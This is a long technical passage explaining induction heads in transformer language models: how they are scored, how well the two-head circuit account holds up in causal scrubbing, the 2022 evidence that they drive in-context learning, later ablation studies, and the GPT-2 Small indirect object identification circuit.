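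Olsson and colleagues made this test their definition. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises its logit (copying). They repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over 10 such sequences. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), which looks for these heads in speech recognition systems, gives a formula for the prefix-matching score when $N$ random tokens appear exactly twice after a start token:

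$$PM = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Here $a_{t,j}$ is the head's attention from position $t$ to position $j$, and the start token is at position 0. The current token last appeared at $t-N$, so the token that followed it is at $t-N+1$. The sum leaves out the last token of the second copy.

In the sequence p q r s p q r s, where $N=4$, an induction head should attend from the second p, q and r (positions 5, 6 and 7) to the first q, r and s (positions 2, 3 and 4). If its attention weights there are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its score is their average, 0.7. With $N=50$, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions scores only about 0.014.

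Any cutoff for induction heads is a choice, since Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with a clear group of heads far above chance. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), which uses sequences of 128 random tokens, counts a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3 and as a previous-token head if it puts more than 0.5 of its attention on the preceding position. The prefix-matching score measures only attention, so a head could score 1 without copying anything. In small models without MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues found that the score agrees well with a measure of matching computed from the weights alone.

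*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had worked at Redwood, warns that "induction head" now has two definitions. Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism in a two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues defined a behavior, which researchers can measure in a model of any size without knowing what produces it. A high score in a model with billions of parameters is therefore evidence of the behavior, but not of the two-head mechanism. The post also suggests that some heads do complicated work on ordinary text and fall back on induction when the tokens are random and nothing else helps. A low score can also mislead, since the author reports in a reply to a comment that some heads in GPT-2 Small depend heavily on distant context but score low on this test.

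### How much the two-head account explains

Scherlis tested the account by replacing attention patterns in a two-layer model with idealized ones and comparing the increase in loss with the increase from removing each head. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one position back preserved 99% of that head's contribution to reducing the loss. Making the induction head attend only to the start token and to exact matches of the current token preserved about 65% of its contribution. Adding matches of the last two tokens, so that A B C ... A B leads to C, preserved another 10 percentage points.

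Redwood followed this in 2022 with a stricter test, which it called causal scrubbing. The test replaces everything that is unimportant under a hypothesis about the circuit with activations from a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change. Unlike Scherlis's replacements, this also tests where the information in each query, key and value comes from.

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Two second-layer heads looked like induction heads, and one first-layer head mostly attended to the previous token. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which repeating an earlier continuation tends to predict better than bigram statistics. The model's loss there was 0.160, and feeding the two induction heads a different text raised it to 0.213. A hypothesis's score is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that it recovers.

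The textbook account claims that the query comes from the current token's embedding, the key from the previous-token head's copy of the token one position back, and the value from the attended token's embedding. The first row of the table shows how much of the gap each of these three claims recovers alone and how much they recover together. The other rows show later refinements.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
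|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three positions for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves the previous-token head and three same-token heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats the same-token heads as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

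With all three textbook claims imposed together, the loss was about 0.194, much closer to the loss of the model without working induction heads than to that of the intact model. The claim about queries was the weakest. In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the three separate ones (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36), so moderate errors in each part combine into a large error overall.

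The first refinement allows for first-layer heads that partly attend to their own position. Such a head changes the vector of "urs" in much the same way in every text, so the induction head's weights can adapt to the change. The textbook account leaves this change out. The refined version keeps it but takes the attention patterns from another text, so that they can't carry information about the current one. This refinement raised the total to 62%.

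The second refinement lets queries and keys use the current token and the two before it. At the second "urs", both " D" and "urs" match the earlier text, and a longer match is better evidence that the same continuation will follow. The total rose to 76%.

To raise the total further, the researchers had to deal with three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. In one example, such a head attended from " Democratic" to every " Democratic" in the text. Its attention pattern depends on where the copies are, so substituting a pattern from another text ruins its output. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unchanged brought the total to 91%, but this hypothesis explains less because it doesn't describe what the heads do.

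The last row reflects a more specific claim about the three heads. A first-layer head reads only token embeddings, so attending to another copy of " Democratic" gives the same output as attending to the current one. The researchers therefore treated the three heads as if they always attended to the current position. Doing this for the queries, while returning to the earlier treatment of the keys, gave 86%. Much of the remaining gap came from the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it partly skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". Allowing for a few such exceptions raised the total to 89%.

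### Matching by degrees

Redwood's results suggest that induction heads take account of several earlier tokens, but don't show how the heads weigh a partial match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this weighting in a simplified setting. It uses generated sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. Each sequence has its own random probabilities, so a model must work them out from the sequence itself.

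A basic n-gram model finds every earlier place where the same $k$ tokens occurred and counts what came next. Earlier theoretical work described induction heads in the same way. But exact matches are rare when $k$ is large or the text is short, and strict counting gives zero probability to any token that has not yet followed the current context.

D'Angelo and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can do something more flexible. In their construction, $k$ first-layer heads copy the tokens one, two and up to $k$ positions back, and a second-layer head compares these copies with the last $k$ tokens. Each token that agrees adds an amount $\beta_r$ to the attention score, where $r$ is how far back it is. The softmax turns the scores into exponentials, so the predicted probability of token $m$ is

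$$p(m) = \frac{\sum_{M} e^{|\beta|_M}\, N_M(m)}{\sum_{M} e^{|\beta|_M}\, N_M}$$

Here $M$ is a set of places where an earlier context agrees with the current one, $|\beta|_M$ is the sum of $\beta_r$ over those places, and $N_M$ is the number of earlier positions whose context agrees in exactly those places. $N_M(m)$ counts only the positions where the next token was $m$. Each earlier position adds weight to the token that came next, and this weight grows exponentially with how well the position's context matches the current one.

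Consider the sequence X A B, then Y A C four times, then X A. With $k=2$, there are 15 earlier positions to compare:

- B followed the same two tokens, X A, once.
- C followed A four times, but with Y before it instead of X.
- The other ten positions match in neither place and hold X, Y or A.

If $\beta$ is 2 for both places, the vote for B is $e^4$, or 54.6. The four votes for C are $e^2$ each, 29.6 in total, and the other ten positions have one vote each. B therefore gets a probability of 0.58, C gets 0.31, and the remaining tokens share 0.11. If $\beta$ is 5, B gets 0.97. As $\beta$ grows, the result approaches strict counting, which gives B a probability of 1 from a single occurrence. If $\beta$ is 0, context has no effect and each token's probability is its overall frequency among these positions.

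The same formula can be written as a mixture of predictions based on two matching tokens, one matching token and no match, with weights of 0.43, 0.41 and 0.16 in this example. This resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical technique that mixes n-gram models of different lengths, except that here the weights depend on how many matches the text contains. If X A had never occurred before, the weight on two-token matches would be zero, and the head would rely on shorter matches without needing a separate rule.

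A start-of-text token adds a second kind of smoothing. In the construction, it receives the same attention score in every text and contributes equally to the predicted probability of every token. With very large $\beta$ and a suitable score, this is equivalent to adding 1 to the count of every token. The example has a vocabulary of five, so B would get a probability of $(1+1)/(1+5)$, or 0.33, and each of the others 0.17. Attention to the start token may therefore help keep the head's predictions from being overconfident, even though the head can look idle.

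To test whether transformers learn to do this in training, D'Angelo and colleagues also trained models, with five tokens and $k=2$. One was a standard two-layer transformer with MLP layers. When contexts ending in the same token tended to have similar continuations, the trained models spread their attention over full and partial matches, as the formula predicts. A version that trained only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, with all other weights fixed in advance, did as well as these models. In the models whose weights could be compared directly with the construction, $\beta_1$ was larger than $\beta_2$, so agreement on the most recent token counted for more.

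These are small models on artificial data. The construction also uses attention weights directly as probabilities, while an induction head in a language model is one of many components that add to the logits. The formula is therefore better evidence of how such a head may distribute its attention than of the probabilities a language model outputs.

### How simple the algorithm is

The 35% result counts only partly against the textbook account, because much of the shortfall concerns how the model carries out the steps. The increases from 35% to 62% and from 76% to 86% came mostly from allowing for fixed changes to each token's vector and for heads that read the current token through its other copies, neither of which changes the rule that the circuit follows. The increase from 62% to 76% came from matching more than one token, which does change the rule. The size of each increase depends on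 the order in which the researchers added the refinements, and they measured the increases in one small model.

*Some common confusion about induction heads* more tentatively describes the two-head circuit as probably the best description that uses a single path each for queries, keys and values. It leaves open whether that description is mostly true with details missing or covers only a small part of what these heads do. Based on both studies, "find the last A and copy what came next" is too simple even for two-layer models. The algorithm is still simple, but it is closer to a weighted vote than to a lookup. The head attends to tokens in proportion to how closely their earlier contexts resemble the current one, and raises those tokens' logits.

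Larger models have several induction heads, which don't all treat earlier matches the same way. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) distinguishes heads that specialize in long matches from those that specialize in short ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, Saanum (2025) found that when a token has occurred several times before, some heads attend more to what followed its first occurrence and others to what followed its most recent one. Some also take into account the token before the repeated one.

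The matched tokens don't have to be identical either. Transformer Circuits Thread describes a "fuzzy" induction head that responds to rhyme in poetry. From the end of "gleam", it attends back to the line break after "dream", using a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the mechanism gets more complex in larger models but the core principle stays the same. The rhyming head fits that view, since it still finds an earlier match and attends to what came next. But nobody has traced the full circuit in a large model as Elhage and colleagues did in a small one, so the evidence that the principle carries over is mainly behavioral.

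## The 2022 study of 34 models

Olsson and colleagues had no traced circuit for large models, so they had to build an indirect case. They followed 34 transformers through training to see what else changed when induction heads appeared. They also removed single heads from the small models, more than 50,000 times in all, to see what was lost. They compare this to how neuroscientists study part of the brain by watching it develop and by examining patients in whom it is injured.

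The case consists of six arguments for claim (b), that induction heads produce most in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues rated each argument separately for small models without MLP layers, small models with them, and large models:

| Argument that induction heads produce most in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both appear at the same time in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
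| 2. Changing the architecture moves both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Removing the heads removes the learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| 4. Some of the heads do more than literal copying | – | – | Plausibility |
| 5. The known mechanism should have this effect | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| 6. Large models look like small ones | – | – | Analogy |

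They also rated a weaker claim, that induction heads produce some in-context learning. They consider the ablations strong evidence for it in both kinds of small model. They consider the mechanism strong evidence in small models and medium evidence in large ones. Neither claim has support from ablations in large models.

### Models and measurements

The small models have one to six layers, with 12 heads per layer, and come in versions with and without MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues trained them on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of each. They trained a second set on internet books alone to check whether the results depended on the data. The six full-scale models, which Anthropic also used for other projects, range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. These have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, mostly taken each time the number of training steps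 doubled. The second argument depends on a fourth series, which has a modified attention layer. Each model had a single training run.

Besides the prefix-matching score, Olsson and colleagues gave each head a copying score based on its behavior on random tokens. They computed the head's direct effect on every logit, subtracted the average, and set negative values to zero. They then divided the attended token's increase by the total increase over the tokens in the sequence, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, this score agrees well with the eigenvalue test.

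### A jump early in training

The first argument is about timing. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the token-loss difference rises from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and it stays there for the rest of training. Before this window, the loss largely stops falling after about the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it keeps falling well beyond that point. Induction heads form in the same window, when some heads' prefix-matching scores rise abruptly. Olsson and colleagues call the whole transition a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

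The transition is large enough to show up as a bump in the overall loss curve, where the loss briefly falls faster. Many abilities that interest researchers, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to be visible there. To see how the predictions themselves changed, Olsson and colleagues recorded every snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They then plotted the snapshots along the two directions in which these lists of losses varied most. The path of each model with more than one layer turns sharply during the transition. One-layer models show no bump or turn, form no induction heads, and never develop much in-context learning.

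Olsson and colleagues use the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* as an illustration, not as systematic evidence, of how predictions change during the window. The last token of "The Dursleys" becomes much easier to predict because the name has appeared before. The first "Mrs Potter" becomes harder to predict because "Mrs" has occurred twice by then, both times before "Dursley", so the model predicts "Dursley" again. This mistake is better evidence for induction than the success, since almost any improvement in the model could make a repeated name easier to predict, but few would make "Potter" harder.

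They also looked for an external cause. The window doesn't match any scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay, and the small models trained on books went through the same transition. But the paper is not entirely consistent about the timing. Its section on model details puts the phase change in small models at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the gradual increase in learning rate over the first 1.5 billion.

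Later work shows that the window depends on how a model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured when prefix-matching scores begin to rise in models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. If each training step uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, the rise begins after about

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

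training tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 sequences per step and about 410 million for 512.

The 2022 models all had the same context length and, early in training, about the same number of tokens per step, so their changing at about the same time is less surprising and should not count as dozens of independent coincidences. But the formula doesn't reproduce the 2022 window. Those models used about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, for which the formula puts the change at less than 0.4 billion tokens. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to contexts of at most 2,048 tokens. The slow increase in learning rate may also have delayed the change in the 2022 models.

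### What else could explain the jump

More than 75% of the final token-loss difference appears during the window. Olsson and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about crediting all of this to induction heads.

Most importantly, both changes may have a common cause. An induction head works only if one layer can use what another has written to the residual stream. If the phase change is when a model learns to combine layers in general, many other mechanisms could form along with induction heads and produce part of the improvement.

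The evidence on timing is also coarse in large models. For all but the two largest, the snapshots near the window were taken at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside it. Two changes a billion tokens apart could therefore look simultaneous.

The third reason is that the mechanisms behind the 0.4-nat difference may change after the jump, even though the difference itself stays constant. As training goes on, the model also gets better at predicting the 50th token. To stay 0.4 nats better at the 500th, it has to extract information that is probably harder to get, perhaps by other means. The argument is therefore stronger for models that have just gone through the phase change than for fully trained ones.

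Olsson and colleagues found it strange that small and large models have about the same token-loss difference, whichever positions they compared. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. After that, all the models improve by about the same amount. The token-loss difference leaves out those first ten tokens, so it may miss most of what large models do better with context. Part of their early advantage may instead come from knowing more about the world.

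One earlier result seemed to conflict with the hypothesis. O'Connor and Andreas had found that reducing the context to its nouns could improve a model's predictions, even though induction depends on which word followed which. But this happened only when they retrained the model on the altered text, and the differences were small. Their experiments without retraining fit the hypothesis.

### Induction in a single layer

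The second argument replaces observation with an experiment. A one-layer model can't do induction because the key at each position carries no information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that it does. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ has a trainable number $\alpha^h$, and its key at position $j$ becomes

$$\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k^h_{j-1}$$

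where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training can therefore set how much of each key comes from the token itself and how much from the one before.

Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 0.1, nine tenths of the key at "Okafor" comes from "Ms", so a head that matches identical tokens will attend from the second "Ms" to "Okafor". The value at "Okafor" is unchanged, so this single head copies "Okafor", which otherwise takes two heads in different layers.

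If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the jump, and deeper ones might show it earlier. If they are only one of several sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. In-context learning formed in the one-layer model with smeared keys but not in the ordinary one, and the two-layer model with smeared keys improved earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

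This helps with the problem of a common cause, because a one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, so learning to combine layers can't explain its jump. But smeared keys could help with more than induction. For example, they let a head treat "dog" differently after "hot" than after "panting". Olsson and colleagues tested smeared keys only in models with one and two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, which allows for other mechanisms in bigger models.

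Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) extend this idea in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*. Their design mixes each position's key and value with those of the previous position, using four trainable numbers per head. They tested it on sequences of random tokens in which each repeated token was followed by the same token as before. One layer with this change learned to predict those following tokens perfectly, and it learned faster than two standard layers. A single standard layer struggled. The change didn't help with memorizing fixed three-token sequences.

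Xu and colleagues also trained models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters. They report that the change improved performance or sped up learning at scales from toy models up to 19 billion parameters. This is some evidence that easier induction is useful in large models, but benchmark scores and training speed don't measure how much of in-context learning comes from induction heads.

### Removing heads one at a time

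Ablation is the strongest of the six arguments, at least in attention-only models. In these models, only the heads can use earlier tokens, so all in-context learning must come from them. Olsson and colleagues found that nearly all of it comes from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. This difference can grow even when the model predicts worse at both the 50th and 500th tokens, because it measures only the gap between their losses. Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and removing a head raises these to 3.3 and 2.7. The difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of the language or the context, so when an ablation damages that knowledge, context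 makes up for more of it late in a text than early on.

They therefore also compared the ablations with the phase change in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of two positions in the text. For each model, they listed how the loss on each of the 10,000 test tokens changed between the start and the end of the window, and how it changed when they removed a single head. For induction heads, the two sets of changes tended to go in opposite directions, so removing such a head partly undoes the phase change.

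The result of removing a head is harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. Removal could disrupt later MLP layers even if the head had no useful role, or have little effect if those layers work well enough without it. Some results in this series also remain unexplained: the ablation effects were far less sharply peaked in the four-layer model than in any other, and one induction head in the six-layer model had the opposite effect on in-context learning from the rest. Olsson and colleagues call the evidence from models with MLP layers only suggestive.

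The researchers did not ablate heads in the full-scale models because it would have taken too much compute. Larger models have more heads, and each test takes longer, so the compute needed to test every head grows with about the 1.33 power of the number of parameters. By that rule, a full set of ablations takes about 10,000 times as much compute for the largest of these models as for the smallest.

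### Heads that translate and match templates

Literal repetition accounts for only a small part of what people mean by learning from context. The fourth argument is that induction heads in large models also do more abstract things. Olsson and colleagues examined three heads in the 40-layer model, all of which meet their definition on random tokens:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
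|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Template matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Olsson and colleagues list the template head at layer 8 in their table but at layer 26 in the text, in both the PDF and the web version of the paper.

The literal copying head repeats names and phrases from earlier in a passage, such as "Dursley" and "a small son". The translation head works on a sentence given in English, then French, then German. As the model processes each translation, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next, so its attention jumps back and forth where the languages order their words differently. The translation head's copying score is low even on random tokens, so it meets the copying part of the definition much less clearly than the other two heads do.

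The template head comes closest to learning a task. The prompt is a list of word pairs, each followed by a colon and a number. A month and an animal get 0, a month and a fruit get 1, a color and an animal get 2, and a color and a fruit get 3. At the colon after a new pair, the head should attend to an earlier line of the same type. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "gray bird", even though only "gray bird" shares a word with it. Over a range of similar problems, the head put about 65% of its attention on correct positions. Evenly spread attention would put about 25% there, since the four types are chosen at random.

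Olsson and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the same heads also copy random tokens. The heads may follow a general rule, "find something similar and repeat what followed", of which literal copying is the simplest case. For example, translating English into English is copying. Alternatively, a head may copy literally when it reads token embeddings and behave more abstractly when it reads vectors that earlier layers have processed. If those layers give an English word and its French translation similar vectors, a head that matches similar vectors will match the two words without any change to its own weights.

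If the second explanation is right, much of the abstract work happens before the induction head. That matters for claim (b), because the head would then be necessary for the translation but only part of the mechanism. It is also unclear how common such heads are, since the researchers picked these three of the model's 1,600 heads for being interesting. They also didn't remove the heads to see whether the model got worse at translating or matching templates. This is why they rate the argument only as making the hypothesis plausible.

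### From the mechanism to large models

The fifth argument is based on how the circuit works. A longer text gives an induction head more examples to match, so the head should help more later in a text than earlier, which is what the token-loss difference measures. For small models, Olsson and colleagues can draw this conclusion from the weights without running the model.

The argument shows that induction heads should contribute something, but not how much. Olsson and colleagues extend it to most of the learning only for two-layer attention-only models, where they argue by elimination. The only other candidate they see is the ordinary copying head, but one-layer models also have copying heads and never show the jump. Even for the two-layer models, they rate the argument as weak evidence that induction heads account for most of the learning.

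The sixth argument extends the conclusion to large models by analogy. Every model in the study with more than one layer goes through the phase change, forms induction heads, gains about the same amount of in-context learning and follows a similar path in the plot of losses. Olsson and colleagues would expect some sign in these measurements if large models worked differently, and they see none.

The paper's appendix reports some differences between the small attention-only models and the full-scale models. In the small models, induction heads form in the last layer. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most of them lie in the first half of the network, where many later layers can process their output. The head scores also separate less sharply in the full-scale models. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, so they find the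 token that followed last time and lower its logit. None of these differences contradicts the hypothesis.

Larger models have more heads, which can combine in more ways. If all these combinations form during the phase change, those unrelated to induction could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues find this alternative the most compelling. The one-layer experiment with smeared keys can't rule it out, because it only shows what is enough to produce a jump in a tiny model, and a large model may use something else.

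Larger models do contain these heads. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioral definition to public models in a comment published with the paper. He found likely induction heads in models including GPT2-XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B, mostly from the middle layers onward.

### Later ablations in models with MLP layers

Two studies from 2026 re-examine models with MLP layers, the weakest part of the table. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tested eight small open models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Each had at least one head with a prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98, where chance is about 0.01. He set the output of the highest-scoring head to zero and measured the effect on a synthetic task of completing a repeated sequence. For comparison, he also removed 24 random heads, one at a time, and the whole MLP block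 in the induction head's layer.

| Model | Damage from removing the top induction head | Damage from removing the MLP block in that layer | Head's effect relative to random heads (z-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.57 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.89 |
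| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.25 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.07 |

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a head's effect exceeds the average for random heads. Only OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M showed a statistically significant effect. With 24 random heads, the lowest p-value the test could give was 0.04. Saldaña Ulloa describes the damage from removing the MLP block as comparable to or larger than that from removing the head. It was larger in five of the eight models, but smaller in the three where the head had a significant effect.

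He concludes only that induction circuits play a causal part in in-context learning, not that attention matters more than MLP layers. The experiment can't support much more than that. An MLP block has no access to earlier tokens, so it can't copy a random sequence alone. If removing it damages copying, then copying depends on it in some way, perhaps because later layers need its output to work normally. An MLP block is also much larger than a single head, so deleting it may disrupt the model more generally. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which of the two does more of the copying.

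Induction heads may still be important in the GPT-2 family despite the small effects there, because other heads can do the same work, as Wang found in GPT-2 Small. But the retest undermines any argument based on removing one head in one kind of model. It supports the weaker claim that induction heads produce some in-context learning in three of the eight models, but doesn't prove that they produce most of it in any of them. It also measures literal copying, the kind of in-context learning where induction heads should do best.

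Removing many heads at once from larger models gives a better test. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues did this in an ordinary 36-layer model with about 3 billion parameters and in two variants that reuse layers. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% to 20% with their averages. For comparison, they did the same with function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To keep the two groups separate, they excluded the top 2% of each kind from the other's ranking.

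In all three models, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, while removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more. Yin and Steinhardt had reported the same split in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). The measure chosen in 2022 therefore favors induction heads, and the result supports their importance on that measure at a scale where Olsson and colleagues had no ablations. It doesn't establish that induction heads produce most of the difference, because it only compares them with one other group of heads.

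Kapl and colleagues also looked at the loss at each position after removing 9% of the heads, or about 50. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing through the text, as expected if these heads use earlier passages as examples. The damage from removing function vector heads largely leveled off after the early tokens, but in the ordinary model it was greater than the damage from removing induction heads even late in the text. Most of the damage from removing function vector heads cancels out in the token-loss difference, because it is about as large at the 50th token as at the 500th.

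## Copying and suppressing names in GPT-2 Small

Removing induction heads shows that copying helps a model predict, but most texts contain many tokens that a head could copy. Two studies of GPT-2 Small examine how the model selects one of them and how it lowers the score of a token it was about to copy. In the first, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the heads that complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

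GPT-2 Small did this well on 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues built from 15 templates and 100 first names. It gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable.

### From two names to one

A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads, which carry out roughly these steps:

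| Heads | Number | Attend from | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| Inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
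| Name-mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | final "to" | various names | Copy "Mary" if the name movers fail |

Ordinary activation patching can't easily trace such a chain. If replacing a head's output changes the answer, the head may have affected the logits directly or through any later head. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which tests one connection at a time. Testing whether an earlier head influences where a name mover attends takes four runs of the model:

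1. Run the original sentence and save every head's output.
2. Do the same for a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to".
3. Run the original sentence again, but give the earlier head its output from the second run and hold all the other heads at their outputs from the first. Save the query that the name mover would compute from this input.
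4. Run the original sentence a last time, replacing only the name mover's query with the saved one. Everything after it runs normally.

The resulting fall in the logit difference measures the strength of the connection. The altered sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name, so it lacks the information the task requires. The tested path can run through MLP layers but not other heads.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Heads L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 contributed most to the correct answer. (L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0.) From the final "to", these name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test whether the heads copy names, the researchers passed names through each head's OV circuit as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less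 than 20% for an average head.

Path patching the name movers' queries led to the four inhibition heads, and path patching the inhibition heads' values led to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Two of the induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, also pass the standard induction test on repeated random tokens. At the second "John", such a head would normally predict "went", because "went" followed "John" earlier. But the circuit uses the head's output as a pointer to the first "John".

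Two replacements provide the evidence for a pointer. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that gave the wrong position for the repeated name, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they did this to the inhibition heads themselves. When they used outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% as large. They didn't work out how the induction heads encode the position, but the result means that a head's score on random tokens is an incomplete guide to what it does in ordinary sentences.

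### Selecting the source

Three heads, called name movers, copy the name, and 13 others help to select it. The name movers would copy either name, so the answer depends on which name they attend to.

The inhibition heads control this with two signals. One carries the identity of the name to avoid, and the other carries its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The logit difference was approximately

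$$2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the identity signal refers to an unrelated name. With both signals intact, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. With both reversed, it gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. In the second case the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it nearly as strongly as they normally copy "Mary". The copying step still worked, but it had the wrong source.

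Position has more than twice the weight of identity. The position seems to be relative, since adding text before the sentence, which shifts both occurrences of "John" equally, did not change the logit difference.

These results complicate claim (a), that many heads copy what they attend to. The claim is true of the name movers, which a count based on OV circuits would include. But such a count doesn't show how a head's source is selected, and most of this circuit is involved in that selection. The inhibition heads contribute by changing another head's query, rather than by raising the logit of the token they attend to.

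The circuit also suggests a way to make the model fail. If the model rules out "John" because the name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so the added text alone doesn't explain the failures. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

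### How complete the circuit is

To measure how much the 26 heads explain, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each remaining head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's 3.56. They call this measure faithfulness.

They averaged separately for each sentence template, so the heads outside the circuit still supplied whatever sentences from that template share, including their grammar. The 87% therefore covers only the choice between two names, not how the model determines that a name should come next. The test also left the MLP layers in place. Removing any one of them after the first made little difference, but removing all of them together brought the logit difference down to −1.1.

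A circuit can be highly faithful without including everything the model uses. A simpler version with 13 heads, none of them negative or backup heads, differed from the full model by only 0.1. If a model has two independent ways to get the answer, a circuit with only one of them would still look faithful.

Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two logit differences still agreed. They did when the removed heads were random sets or one whole class. But when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal made the logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original value. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so they gave little indication of what was missing from the circuit.

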